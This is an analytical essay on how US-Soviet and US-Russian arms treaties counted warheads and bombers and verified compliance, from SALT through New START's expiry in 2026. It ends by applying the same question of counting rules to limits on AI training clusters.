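The discount the Americans argued for also favored them, because in 1979 they had more than three times as many heavy bombers as the Soviets. Early in the START talks, according to Rowny, the Soviets insisted that every weapon on a bomber count the same as a missile warhead. They still held a similar position in 1985, when they proposed a limit of 6,000 "nuclear charges" that, according to the Heritage Foundation's *U.S.-Soviet Arms Talks*, would have included bombs and short-range missiles on American bombers.

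The Soviets gave way on bombs and short-range missiles in 1986. In September Rowny informally suggested to two Soviet officials, Nikolai Chervov and Alexander Bessmertnykh, that all the cruise missiles on a bomber be counted as one warhead. At the Reykjavik summit in October, Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the Soviet General Staff, proposed cutting strategic weapons to 6,000 charges. The Americans said they could agree only if the total left out individual bomber weapons. Akhromeyev then offered to count a bomber carrying only bombs as a single weapon, which Rowny called "entirely satisfactory to us".

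Rowny later said that his proposals had become part of START, which seems to claim too much credit. The treaty followed Akhromeyev's offer on bombs, but it counted each cruise-missile bomber as eight or ten warheads, not one. After the 1987 Washington summit, a White House directive held by the Reagan Library recorded the narrower agreement that a bomber without long-range ALCMs would count as one delivery vehicle and one warhead.

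Rowny's account is still the most direct evidence that the discount was a concession, because it ties American acceptance of the 6,000 limit to the treatment of bomber weapons. It does not show why the Soviets agreed to it. They may have accepted the American argument about slow weapons, or they may have wanted the missile cuts enough to give way on bomber weapons.

By 2010 the two countries had switched positions, and Washington wanted a real count while Moscow resisted it. The evidence on Russian motives is thin. A real count would have left Russia less room under the ceiling, and by Kristensen's estimate Russia had more bomber weapons than the United States. It would also have required the Americans to remove more warheads from other systems, perhaps submarine missiles, but they could later have put them back. Russia had little comparable capacity to add warheads, so it may have seen no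 advantage in such a cut.

### The dispute over New START's rule

The White House announced in March 2010 that New START's ceiling of 1,550 warheads was 30 percent below the Moscow Treaty's upper limit of 2,200. Kristensen replied that the treaty reduced the limit but not the number of weapons, because of what he called a "fake" counting rule. He estimated that the United States had about 2,100 deployed strategic warheads and Russia about 2,600, including weapons for bombers. Under the rule, these arsenals would count as 1,650 and 1,740. That left about 450 American and 860 Russian warheads uncounted, more in total than all the other nuclear-armed states possessed.

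Kristensen also pointed out that New START removed an incentive to move weapons away from bomber bases. Under the American reading of the Moscow Treaty, weapons stored at a bomber base counted, so the Air Force had moved large numbers of bombs and cruise missiles to central storage. Under New START, a base with 22 nuclear B-52s would count as 22 weapons even if its bunkers held hundreds.

Christopher Ford (2010), in *The “New START” Agreement*, calculated how many weapons US bombers could carry. The United States had 44 nuclear B-52s that could each carry 20 weapons and 16 B-2s that could each carry 16, a total of 1,136 weapons that counted as 60. Even with only one warhead on each of its 786 ballistic missiles, it could have had 1,922 warheads ready for use. That figure is an upper bound because it assumes full bombers, and Kristensen's figures imply a stock of only about 510 bomber weapons,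 less than half the capacity. Ford complained that officials and journalists had described the treaty as cutting arsenals by a third, but he was not especially worried about heavily loaded bombers.

The Heritage Foundation's *An Independent Assessment of New START* went further, as did other critics on the right. It called the bomber rule one of the treaty's biggest legal lapses and argued that a Russia willing to exploit these lapses would face no actual limit on its strategic warheads. That overstates the bomber rule's effect, because each bomber still used one of the 700 places for deployed missiles and bombers, though the limit is very loose if a bomber can carry 16 or 20 weapons. The assessment also called the new rule much more permissive than the Moscow Treaty, which it said counted all the warheads at bomber bases. In fact only the United States counted them. Under the Russian practice,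 a parked bomber had counted as zero warheads, and New START raised that to one.

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation defended the rule by arguing that neither country had weapons on its bombers any more. A count of one per bomber was therefore too high if "deployed" meant on the plane, and too low only if the term included stored weapons. Satellites could still count Russian bombers, and the Americans had learned a good deal about what those planes could carry from fifteen years of START I.

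Jeffrey Lewis, in Arms Control Wonk's *Prague Treaty Cuts Are Modest, Real* (2010), agreed that the rule was silly but said that bomber rules always were. None of START I, the Moscow Treaty and New START counted the real loads of bombers, and their methods differed, so he thought the White House was wrong to compare their ceilings. He recalled Colin Powell telling Congress that under START the United States would have 6,500 accountable warheads and 9,500 actual ones. That gap of 3,000 is more than twice the one Kristensen found for both countries in 2010.

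None of this explains why the negotiators picked one and not ten, as Kristensen had asked. When a journalist asked Ellen Tauscher, the State Department official responsible for arms control, to explain the rule, she talked about the importance of the treaty instead. Christopher Ford's figures of 60 American bombers and 79 Russian ones, combined with Kristensen's estimates, imply about 510 American and 940 Russian bomber weapons. At ten per plane, the count would have been 600 and 790, too high by about 90 for the Americans and too low by about 150 for the Russians. Counting ten per plane would have been much more accurate than counting one, and it would not have required access to the bunkers.

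Counting each bomber as ten warheads would also have left less room for missiles. Under the ceiling of 1,550, the United States could have kept 950 warheads on its missiles if its 60 bombers counted as 600, compared with 1,490 if they counted as 60. The negotiators could have avoided the deeper cut by raising the ceiling, but then they would have had a less impressive number to announce. This may have influenced the choice, although no official said so.

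The extra room for missile warheads is the most serious problem with New START's rule, because the usual argument for discounting bomber weapons is that it moves weapons away from missiles. START I limited missile warheads to 4,900, so a party could not use all the room it saved on bombers to add warheads to its missiles. New START had no such limit. As Kristensen noted, either side could use the room it saved on slow bomber weapons to deploy more fast missile warheads.

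Lewis argued that the limit on delivery vehicles mattered more. He estimated that the United States had 798 deployed missiles and bombers under the new rules and would have to remove or convert about 100 to get down to 700. Its missiles alone came to 738, so it could not meet the limit by cutting bombers alone. This explanation works well for the American force but not for the Russian one, which the Union of Concerned Scientists estimated at only 566 deployed delivery vehicles, already well below 700. The Union also estimated that 1,762 American and 1,741 Russian warheads would count under New START, so each country had to remove roughly 200 to comply.

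## Could a party obey the rule and still change the hidden fact?

The negotiators agreed to undercount bombers, and both governments knew roughly by how much. A party could also create an undercount on its own by changing its weapons in ways the agreed measure did not register, as the Soviet Union did with the SS-19 in the mid-1970s.

SALT I's Interim Agreement banned converting launchers for light ICBMs into launchers for heavy ones, but the two sides never agreed on what "heavy" meant. The United States announced in 1972 that it would treat any missile significantly larger than the SS-11, then the largest light missile, as heavy, but the Soviet delegation refused to agree. The two sides agreed only that silo dimensions could grow by no more than 10 to 15 percent. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978), a critical review of the Soviet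 record, reports that the SS-19, which replaced the SS-11, had a volume of about 100 cubic metres, 45 percent more than the SS-11's 69. American intelligence did not find that the Soviets had enlarged the silos beyond the limit, and the State Department concluded that the SS-19 was not a violation.

American monitoring worked in this case, since analysts knew the size of both the missile and the silo. The rule failed because silo size was a poor proxy for missile size. It was also unclear whether a silo could grow by 15 percent in one dimension or in both. A silo 15 percent wider has 32 percent more volume, and one that is also 15 percent deeper has 52 percent more. SALT II settled this by capping the increase in volume at 32 percent. It also defined heavy missiles by their launch-weight and throw-weight, which a photograph does not show.

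### Encrypted telemetry

During a test flight, a missile radios measurements, called telemetry, to its engineers, and the other side can intercept them. Thomas Milburn and Kenneth Watman of Ohio State University (1979) described what each kind of American sensor could detect in a Soviet test. Radars and satellites could track the flight and recognise a new booster. Ships near the impact area could detect MIRVs and estimate the weight of a warhead. Telemetry added details such as fuel flow, which analysts used to calculate the missile's launch-weight and throw-weight.

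Encrypting the telemetry did little to hide a MIRV test, because radar could follow it. Encryption threatened the rules on new missile types and RV weight more, because both depended on throw-weight.

Article XV of SALT II bans deliberate concealment that impedes verification. Under a note to the article, each party may transmit test data by any method, including encryption, but may not deliberately deny the data "whenever such denial impedes verification". The Soviets could thus lawfully encrypt readings unrelated to a treaty limit. To prove a violation, the Americans had to show that the Soviets had deliberately withheld data relevant to some provision, and that the Americans could not properly check that provision without the data.

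The last of these conditions depended on American capabilities, because encryption impeded verification only if the United States could not work out a missile's throw-weight by other means. In that case, a precise complaint would have told the Soviets what American sensors were missing. Rowny was probably referring to this problem when he complained in *Engineer Memoirs* that the Americans "gave in to a 'Catch 22'" on telemetry in December 1978.

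According to the Heritage Foundation, the Soviets encrypted the SS-20's telemetry, but the Americans decoded it. They came to believe that the missile had flown with about 2,000 pounds of ballast and could reach intercontinental range if fuel replaced it. Under the standard the parties later wrote into Article XV, a code the Americans could break might not have impeded verification at all. But the Americans could hardly have explained this to the Soviets without prompting them to change the code.

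The American position on encryption hardened. In 1982 Lowenthal noted that the Soviets were frequently accused of encrypting test data to impede verification, but that US officials denied it had had that effect. In January 1984 President Reagan told Congress that the encryption was a violation. According to the fact sheet with his message (Reagan Library, 1984), the Soviets had a legal duty not to defeat the purpose of SALT II until 1981, when the United States made clear that it would not ratify the treaty. After that they had only a political commitment to observe it. Reagan reported that they had violated both.

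It emphasised the encryption of data from new missiles. The Soviets had begun testing two of these after Lowenthal wrote, the SS-24 in October 1982 and the SS-25 in February 1983. These tests may explain some of the change in the American position, but not the finding about the years before 1981.

The published findings do not identify the missing data, so an outsider cannot tell how much the encryption impeded American monitoring, and the charge is unproven in public. But the rule itself was clearly defective, because it banned encryption only if it impeded monitoring, and only the side making the complaint knew whether it had.

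START I dropped the test of whether encryption impeded verification. Article X required each party to broadcast all the measurements it made on board during a flight test. With limited exceptions, a party could not encrypt them, jam the signal, send it in a narrow beam, or record the data in a capsule for later recovery. Encryption outside those exceptions was a violation regardless of what the other side could learn by other means. After the flight, the testing party had to give the other side tapes of the data and information for interpreting them. It could still withhold a measurement by not making it, but then its own engineers wouldn't have it either.

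### Did the Soviets test the SS-18 for fourteen warheads?

Lowenthal gave no dates or flight data for the reported tests that would have let the SS-18 dispense fourteen RVs, four more than SALT II listed. The dates matter because SALT II's limit on release procedures applied only to flights after 1 May 1979. Suppose that in 1978 an SS-18 released ten RVs and then went through the release manoeuvre four more times with nothing to release. The Soviets would have broken no rule and would have kept what they learned. The same flight in 1980 would have been a violation, even though it released only ten RVs.

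To prove such a violation, the Americans would have had to count the manoeuvres. Milburn and Watman thought observers could infer the number of warheads from the movements of the bus. But the Soviets could have said that the last four manoeuvres were for decoys, which the rule exempted if the missile released them differently from warheads. The Americans would then have needed tracking data good enough to show that the last four manoeuvres matched the first ten.

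Even proof of fourteen release manoeuvres would have shown only that the Soviets had practised releasing fourteen RVs, not that any SS-18 in a silo carried that many. The charge is unproven. The Reagan administration did not include it among the seven issues in its January 1984 report, although it said it was studying others.

### Was the SS-25 a new missile?

SALT II allowed each side one new type of light ICBM. The Soviets declared the SS-24, which carried ten RVs, as theirs. They were also testing the SS-25, a smaller missile with one RV. They said it was a permitted modernisation of the SS-13, which had entered service in the late 1960s. The Americans said the SS-25 was a second new type, which the treaty prohibited.

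The SS-13 and SS-25 both had three stages and used solid fuel, so under the treaty's definition the SS-25 was a new type only if its size or weight differed from the SS-13's by more than 5 percent. The SS-13 was based in silos, while the SS-25 travelled on trucks, which made it much harder to find and destroy. But the definition did not mention mobility, so the Soviets could move an old type of missile from silos to trucks without making it a new type, as long as its size and weight stayed within the limits.

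The main dispute was over throw-weight. In *The SS–X–24 and SS–X–25*, a memorandum for the Deputy Secretary of State, Timbie (1985) wrote that the United States rejected the Soviet claim because of the difference in throw-weight, and mentioned no other measurement. American officials contended that the SS-25 had about twice the throw-weight of the SS-13.

Published figures disagree on whether the SS-25 was within 5 percent of the SS-13 in size and weight. One set of figures gives the SS-13 a length of 21.5 metres and a weight of 45,100 kilograms. *RT-2PM Topol (SS-25)*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, gives the SS-25 a length of 20.5 metres and the same weight, which would put both measurements within 5 percent. Other published figures for the SS-25, 23.5 metres and 50,100 kilograms, would put both outside it. The published diameters disagree even more.

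The Americans also argued that the SS-25 would be a violation even if it belonged to an existing type, as the Soviets claimed. In that case, its RV had to weigh at least half of its throw-weight, a rule meant to prevent a party from quickly converting single-warhead missiles to carry MIRVs. According to the Reagan Library fact sheet, the RV weighed less than half, "based on the one test for which data are available".

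However, both charges depended on the same estimate. Let *T* be the throw-weight of the SS-25, *T*₀ that of the SS-13, and *R* the weight of the SS-25's RV. The Americans were claiming that

*T* > 1.05 × *T*₀, and *R* < 0.5 × *T*.

An overestimate of the throw-weight, *T*, would have made both claims look stronger than they were. If the RV weighed 450 kilograms and the true throw-weight was 900, the RV would be exactly half the throw-weight, which is allowed. Analysts who estimated the throw-weight at 1,000 kilograms would put the RV at 45 percent and conclude that it was a violation. The claim about a new type is less sensitive to such errors, because a missile estimated to have about twice the throw-weight of the SS-13 would be far over the 5 percent limit even if the estimate were somewhat too high.

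In January 1984 the administration called the evidence on the new type "somewhat ambiguous" and the SS-25 a "probable" violation. By December 1985 it had dropped both qualifications. The White House's *Soviet Noncompliance with Arms Control Agreements* (1985), a secret directive since partly declassified, cited "convincing evidence" from nearly three years of tests and called the missile's deployment in 1985 a further violation. It also reaffirmed the finding on RV weight, but the declassified text mentions no additional test to support it. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger called the missile "an unquestionable violation", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Missile Violates Ban, U.S. Charges*.

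The Soviet government replied in June 1985 through its news agency, Tass. It said there was no second new type, only the old SS-13, which it was modernising "in strict accordance" with SALT II, and accused the Americans of making up a new missile to justify two of their own, the Midgetman and the MX. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Say U.S. Tries to Wreck Arms Accords*, which reported the reply, includes no Soviet figure for throw-weight. When Reagan repeated the charges that December, Tass dismissed them as an "anti-Soviet song and dance", the newspaper reported in *Soviets Call Arms Pact Charges New U.S. ‘Song, Dance’*.

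Anyone who knew the two throw-weights could tell whether a missile met the definition of a new type. Monitoring was weaker, because the Americans had to estimate the throw-weights from outside, and by their account the Soviets encrypted the SS-25's test data. The American claim that the SS-25 was a new type is plausible, but the public evidence does not prove it. The claim about RV weight is weaker, because its only published basis is a single test.

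### Missiles in launchers that did not count

A party could also try to put a MIRVed missile into a silo that did not count as MIRVed. Any evidence of this had to come from activity around the silo. Duckett had told Ford that analysts could often recognise a MIRV deployment by its support base. Milburn and Watman expected satellites to photograph missiles on their way to the silos, and infrared and radar sensors to help at night and in cloudy weather. SALT II made this monitoring easier by banning shelters that hid silos from satellites. It also banned storing spare missiles at launch sites.

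Milburn and Watman calculated the odds of hiding a new weapon, which its owner would have to develop, test, produce and deploy unnoticed. Even if the Americans had only a 50 percent chance of detecting each stage, the chance of missing all four would be 0.5⁴, or about 6 percent. Milburn and Watman thought the real chance of detection was much higher.

This calculation assumes that the four chances are independent, but a government that is good at hiding one stage may be good at hiding the others. The calculation is also much less reassuring for a MIRVed missile that the owner already builds lawfully, because only the deployment has to be secret. At the same odds, the owner would succeed half the time. Deploying many missiles secretly would be riskier, since each delivery would give observers another chance to detect the deployment.

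Empty launchers posed a similar problem. Lowenthal warned that if the parties reduced their missiles but left the old launchers intact, either could secretly put missiles back into them. The existing procedures for dismantling a silo required its owner to remove the cables, cut the power connections, blow up the silo and fill it with dirt. An owner could also keep extra missiles for silos already in use. The SS-17 and SS-18 left their silos before their engines ignited, so the silos could be used again. American intelligence agencies disagreed about how quickly the Soviets could reload them. SALT II banned systems for rapid reloading, but its count of launchers would not have included the extra missiles.

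The best-documented suspicion of hidden launchers turned out to be unfounded. In 1973 the Americans discovered that the Soviets were building about 150 silos of a new design in their ICBM fields, although SALT I prohibited new launchers. According to the Heritage Foundation, the silos had doors that could be blown away and suspension equipment like that of a missile launcher. The Soviets said they were launch control facilities. After several years of discussion and a review of the intelligence, the United States closed the matter in early 1977 because the Soviets were using the silos for launch control. The Foundation still worried that the Soviets might convert them later.

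A later charge, also unproven, concerned the SS-16, an ICBM that the Soviets had agreed in SALT II not to deploy. In 1984 the Reagan administration called activities at Plesetsk a "probable violation" of this ban, but said the evidence was ambiguous and it could not reach a definitive conclusion. Plesetsk was one of the test ranges named in SALT II, and launchers used only for testing or training were exempt from the main limits, so seeing a launcher there did not prove that the Soviets had deployed it.

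The type rule also required observers to know which launcher had fired which missile, because launchers took their MIRVed status from the missile. SALT II therefore banned hiding the link between missile and launcher during tests. The White House directive of December 1985 accused the Soviets of doing so with the SS-25. That missile carried a single warhead, so it did not raise the MIRV question, but the same concealment with a MIRVed missile could have kept its launchers out of the count of MIRVed launchers. The directive's published finding does not describe what the Soviets did, so this charge is also unproven in public.

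### Taking a complaint to the Standing Consultative Commission

The two governments discussed such complaints in the Standing Consultative Commission, which they had set up in December 1972. Each sent a commissioner, a deputy and advisers. Robert Buchheim, the American commissioner, described the Commission's work during its sixteenth session, at a September 1979 hearing printed in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979). The Commission met in private and could publish its proceedings only if both commissioners agreed. Buchheim thought secrecy made the discussions more candid but acknowledged that it conflicted with the American preference for openness.

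An American complaint began with an intelligence report of something questionable. Officials from several agencies studied it, and the president decided whether to raise it with the Soviets. Milburn and Watman regarded the Soviet answer as part of verification, because American confidence would rise or fall with how forthcoming it was. They thought the United States could ask a question or prepare a response without the kind of proof a court would require.

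This process worked when the two sides agreed on the facts and the remedy was obvious. By 1976 the Soviets had to dismantle 51 older launchers because they had put new missile submarines into service. Before the Americans could complain, the Soviets admitted in the Commission that they were late with 41 of them. They promised to finish by 1 June and accepted an American demand that no more missile submarines begin sea trials until they had finished. The State Department later reported that the Soviets had met both conditions, although it had noticed "minor procedural discrepancies" at some sites.

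The Commission was less useful when the two sides disagreed about the facts, as they did over the SS-25. It could not rule on which government was right or appoint an expert to weigh the missile. By December 1985 the Americans had raised all but two of their complaints in the Commission or through other diplomatic channels, and the Soviets still maintained they were in full compliance. By then Reagan had ordered the Department of Defense to propose additions to American weapons programmes as a "proportionate response" to violations the Soviets did not correct.

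## Why did New START replace most of the presumptions with inspected counts?

The Standing Consultative Commission could not settle disputes over hidden facts, because neither government could inspect the other's weapons on site. Under START I, which entered into force in 1994, American and Russian inspectors visited each other's missile bases and examined the front ends of missiles. But the treaty's totals still came from counting rules, and by 2009 those totals were far above the number of weapons the two countries had loaded.

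### What START I still counted in 2009

START I counted other launchers besides the fifty empty Peacekeeper silos as holding missiles they no longer held. The US Navy had converted four Trident submarines to carry conventional cruise missiles, and their 96 tubes could no longer hold a ballistic missile. According to *Deployed and Non-Deployed Launchers*, START I still counted all 96 as deployed launchers. Because the number of deployed missiles had to match the number of tubes, some missiles in a storage bunker counted as deployed while others next to them did not.

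The Union of Concerned Scientists compared START I's totals with a count of what each country had actually deployed, using the American reading of the Moscow Treaty. The Russian figures in the third column are estimates.

| | START I count | Actually deployed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| US warheads | 5,916 | 2,202 | 3,714 |
| US missiles and bombers | 1,188 | 798 | 390 |
| Russian warheads | 3,897 | 2,504 | 1,393 |
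| Russian missiles and bombers | 809 | 566 | 243 |

The fact sheet's other figures account for the whole American difference of 390. The United States had 100 empty silos, the 96 converted tubes, 48 tubes on two submarines in dry dock, and 146 bombers that it did not intend for nuclear missions. Most of the difference in warheads came from missiles that carried fewer warheads than they could hold. Trident missiles carried an average of four out of up to twelve, and most Minuteman IIIs carried one out of a possible three.

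Ukraine's count of warheads that had already gone to Russia included bomber weapons as well as the 580 counted on ICBMs. The Arms Control Association lists 352 bomber weapons for January 1998, which brings the total to 932. By January 2000, the total had fallen to 526, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. and Soviet/Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces*. Ukraine had no warheads left to remove, so the count fell only because it had fewer missiles and bombers.

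These overcounts did little harm under START I's ceiling of 6,000, which both countries already met, but New START lowered the ceiling to 1,550. The United States had almost four times that many warheads by START I's rules, but had to remove only about 200 by New START's. The counting method therefore strongly affected how deep the cuts would be.

There was a case for keeping the old method. The Union of Concerned Scientists pointed out that START I's overcount reflected "upload potential", the room to add warheads to missiles and missiles to empty launchers. Counting only loaded warheads left this potential out, and the omission favoured the United States because it had more missiles and bombers than Russia.

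New START set a separate limit of 800 on launchers and bombers, whether deployed or not. This restricted the number of empty silos and tubes a party could keep and later refill. The limit did not deal with lightly loaded missiles, because a Trident counts once whether it carries four warheads or eight.

### From a declared number to a counted front end

Under New START, a launcher counts as deployed only if it contains a missile. When a Trident submarine goes into a long overhaul, for example, crews remove its missiles. Neither the missiles nor the empty tubes then count toward the limit of 700 on deployed systems, but the tubes still count toward the limit of 800, which includes nondeployed launchers. According to the Congressional Research Service, systems remain subject to the limits until their owner converts or eliminates them.

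Under New START, each deployed missile counts as the number of reentry vehicles on it. The parties exchanged lists of the number of warheads on individual missiles, as the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains. They also put a unique identifier on every missile and bomber, and notified each other whenever a missile went into a launcher or came out of one. Inspectors at a silo could therefore check a specific claim, such as that the missile there carried three reentry vehicles.

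The *Annex on Inspection Activities to the Protocol to the Treaty* sets out how they did so:

1. The inspectors name a base. Within an hour, the host must stop taking missiles out of the base, keep closed silo doors shut, and start no work on installing or removing RVs.
2. The inspectors choose a missile. If it is in a silo, they can check the silo's coordinates with a satellite receiver against those in the treaty's data.
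3. They watch the top of the launcher, normally from no more than 50 metres away, while crews open it. They can also look inside any vehicle that crews use to remove the front section.
4. The crews may prepare the front section out of sight and put a cover over each RV. The inspectors examine the room or vehicle before and afterwards to make sure that nobody has hidden an RV there.
5. Each inspector can then look at the front section for up to 15 minutes, from no more than five metres away. The number of RVs must equal the number the host declared.

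The covers hide the design of the warheads. Inspectors can measure hard covers before crews put them on, which makes it difficult to fit two RVs under a cover meant for one.

A front section may also carry other objects that the host declares to be non-nuclear. The host must then demonstrate this to the inspectors, and may use a neutron detector, since the plutonium in a warhead emits neutrons. The escorts take two readings of the background radiation well away from the missile and average them. If the average is *B*, the object passes when its own average reading is no higher than

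*B* + 4√*B*, rounded up.

With a background of 100 counts, the threshold is 140. Random counts typically vary by about the square root of their average, so the formula allows for four times the usual variation, and an inert object will rarely fail by chance. But a weak neutron source could pass if it added fewer than 40 counts. The allowance grows with the background, so under the annex the escorts must find another place for the background readings if the average is above 450, unless the parties agree otherwise.

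These inspections did not establish that an RV contained a nuclear warhead. New START counted every RV on a deployed missile as one warhead, so a dummy would have been counted too. In the notation of the first section, the treaty still used an observable *O* in place of a hidden fact *H*, but an RV on a missile is a much better proxy for a warhead than a silo door is. New START also kept some older presumptions. It treated test and training launchers as non-deployed even when they contained a missile, and it counted each bomber as one warhead.

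Inspectors could see only a sample of the missiles, so they were much more likely to find a large violation than a small one. The treaty allowed 18 inspections a year of all kinds. Suppose that ten of them examined randomly chosen missiles, and that a party with 500 missiles had secretly added three RVs to each of 50, for a total of 150 extra warheads. The inspectors would have a 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent, chance of finding at least one overloaded missile in a year, and about an 88 percent chance in two years. If the party had overloaded only five missiles, the chance in a year would be about 10 percent, but the party would have gained only 15 warheads.

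### The same look under START I

New START had inspectors verify warhead numbers, although on 2 April 2010, six days before the signing, the Union of Concerned Scientists expected that they probably would not. That was a natural inference from START I, which used inspections for a different purpose.

START I's inspectors had to determine whether a missile carried more RVs than the treaty attributed to it. They answered this yes-or-no question on a report form, according to a U.S. Defense Department page on the inspections. If an SS-18 counted as ten warheads and the inspectors saw six RVs, they answered no and the missile still counted as ten. Under New START, the same missile would count as six. If its owner had declared ten, the inspectors would have found an error in the declaration.

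Inspectors needed much the same access under both treaties. START I's inspection annexes, which begin with *Procedures for the Inspection of Covered Objects, Containers, Launch Canisters, Vehicles*, also let them watch the top of a launcher from 50 metres and check that nobody removed an RV. New START added a requirement that each side declare a number of RVs for each missile and that the inspectors' count match it. The similar access probably made this change easier to accept, because fifteen years of START I had already shown each side what the other's inspectors could see.

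Counting objects under covers could be difficult. START I had a special procedure for the SS-25, which counted as one warhead. Inspectors measured the cover twice, and the averages had to be within 5 percent of those from an earlier demonstration. Presumably the Americans wanted to be sure that a large cover hid only one reentry vehicle.

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* calls the checking of actual warhead numbers a significant improvement and says no earlier treaty had included it. The Heritage Foundation's *New START: Potemkin Village Verification* emphasised what the negotiators had dropped, and argued that little of START I's system survived intact. That system had twelve types of inspections and exhibitions, as well as monitoring at plants that assembled mobile ICBMs. Both points have merit because they concern different kinds of cheating. An inspector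 at a silo can find an extra warhead on a declared missile but not a missile that the owner never declared, which monitors at a factory gate have a better chance of finding.

### What access costs

An inspected count is more accurate than a counting rule, but the owner must let foreign officers onto its missile bases. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this exposure is the main obstacle to arms control in general. Monitoring has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that the other side gains a military advantage.

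They developed this argument in a model with two states, *A* and *B*. *B* can arm in secret at a cost of *k* per period, and each attempt succeeds with probability λ. If *B* admits no inspectors, *A* detects an attempt with probability τ, using only its own satellites and spies. Let *S* be the total value that a deal saves the two states by avoiding an arms race or war. Let *G* be *B*'s gain from arming successfully, compared with what it would get after being caught and punished. The discount factor δ, which is less than 1, gives future periods less weight. A deal without inspectors is possible only if

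δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ*G* − *k*.

The left side is the largest loss *A* can threaten *B* with for cheating, multiplied by the chance that *B* either succeeds, which *A* then sees, or fails and gets caught. The right side is *B*'s expected gain minus the cost of arming. With invented values δ = 0.95, λ = 0.1, *k* = 0.2, *S* = 2 and *G* = 10, the deal is possible only if τ is at least about 0.33. If *A*'s satellites cannot reach that value, *B* has to admit inspectors. But the inspectors may learn things that would help *A* in a war, and *A* might then do better by breaking the deal.

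Counting rules can be understood as a way around a low τ. American satellites had almost no chance of seeing an extra warhead inside a silo, so SALT II limited things the satellites could see, even though this produced some overcounts. New START instead made inspections less revealing, since an inspector looking at covered reentry vehicles learns how many there are but little about their design.

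This fits Coe and Vaynman's account of the Cold War, in which most superpower agreements covered only arms that each side could monitor by itself, and the two sides agreed to inspections in the rare cases where these would reveal little else. They see the same pattern between the world wars. Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses, and the most successful limits covered large warships, whose construction other states could follow through espionage.

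Vaynman has since argued that domestic upheaval can also make an agreement possible. In her account, states that expect deception may take a calculated risk on intensive verification when the other side's politics are uncertain. The Soviet Union's acceptance of inspectors in its last years seems to fit this argument.

Civilian uses also make a technology harder to limit. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) point out in *Dual Use Deception* that almost all technology has both military and civilian uses, and that states want to restrict the military uses without losing the civilian ones. The RV on a nuclear missile was an easy case because no civilian industry depends on it. Limiting RVs does not harm the economy, and an inspector who counts them learns no commercial secrets.

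Rockets are a harder case because a booster built for an ICBM can also launch a satellite. New START treated launchers at space launch facilities as non-deployed whether or not they held an ICBM. This avoided restricting space launches, but it made the count depend on a launcher's location rather than its contents. A rule that counted every look-alike would have burdened civilian users with the overcount.

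### The end of inspections and of the treaty

Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). In February 2023, Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START, saying Russia could not allow Americans to inspect its nuclear sites while Washington and its NATO allies were openly seeking Russia's defeat in Ukraine.

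Coe and Vaynman's theory offers one possible explanation for Russia's suspension of the treaty. The inspection procedures had not changed, but what inspectors might learn at a Russian base became more sensitive once the United States was arming Ukraine. The evidence for this is mostly Putin's statement, and he may also have used the treaty to put pressure on Washington. The theory does not explain the first three years of the halt in inspections, which began because of COVID-19.

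Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) reports that Russia also stopped the required exchanges of data in 2023, although both governments said they would keep to the numerical limits. From then on, the warhead limit depended on each side's word. The Americans had opposed a similar arrangement for MIRVs in 1975.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to observe its limits for another year if the United States did the same, but President Trump did not accept and said he wanted a new treaty that included China. Thomas DiNanno, the American under secretary of state for arms control, said that an extension would not have benefited the United States even if it had been legally possible. The Kremlin reported that American and Russian negotiators had agreed that talks needed to start quickly.

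On 19 November 2026, Trump, Putin and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their joint statement set out no steps toward limits on nuclear arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) adds that they gave no timetable. Xi did not repeat China's usual condition that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it joins in arms control, but he did not say he had dropped it. As of December 2026, New START had no successor.

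### What outsiders can still count

Satellites can still photograph silos, missile submarines and bombers, so an outside observer can roughly count most of the launchers and bombers that New START limited to 800. Mobile missiles are harder to count because they move. It is also less certain whether a particular silo holds a missile, because the parties no longer notify each other when they install or remove one.

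The limit that satellites could check was also the one that left the United States the least room. The U.S. State Department's *New START Treaty Aggregate Numbers of Strategic Offensive Arms* (2020) lists 800 U.S. launchers and bombers in September 2020, exactly the number allowed. The United States also had 675 deployed missiles and bombers, against a limit of 700, and 1,457 warheads by the treaty's count, against a limit of 1,550. To add another silo or submarine tube, it would first have had to eliminate or convert an existing launcher or bomber.

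Outsiders cannot count the warheads on the missiles. Experts estimated in early 2026 that the United States and Russia each had about 1,700 deployed strategic warheads, some 250 more than either declared in 2020, when Russia's total was 1,447. The difference does not show that either country added warheads, because the estimates include weapons stored for bombers, which makes them higher than the treaty's count.

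Analysts outside government also have less data than they had under START I. Kristensen complained in *New START Aggregate Numbers Released* that the first public fact sheet contained just six numbers, whereas START I's had been extensive. Analysts can still apply START I's warhead numbers to the launchers they see, but the total is roughly what a force could carry. For the United States in 2009, it was 2.7 times the number of warheads deployed.

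## What hidden fact would a counting rule for AI clusters stand for, and what rules exist?

Outsiders can observe an AI data centre about as well as a missile silo. Satellites can photograph the building, its cooling equipment and the heat it gives off, but not the computation running inside. A government that wanted to limit the training of advanced AI models would face much the same problem SALT II's negotiators had with warheads, and might try to solve it with a counting rule.

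### Chips, clusters and the work they do

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Developers *train* a model by running large amounts of data through it and repeatedly adjusting the weights to improve the results. *Inference* means running the finished model, for example to answer a user's question. Both consist mostly of multiplying and adding numbers, and an AI chip is a processor built to do a great many of these operations at once. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can do about 10¹⁵ of them a second with 16-bit numbers.

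A single H100 chip running at full speed would need about 3,000 years to train a model that takes 10²⁶ operations. Developers therefore connect thousands of chips into a cluster that works on one computation. The links between chips, both within and between machines, are called the interconnect. The chips repeatedly exchange results during training, so slow links leave them waiting for data.

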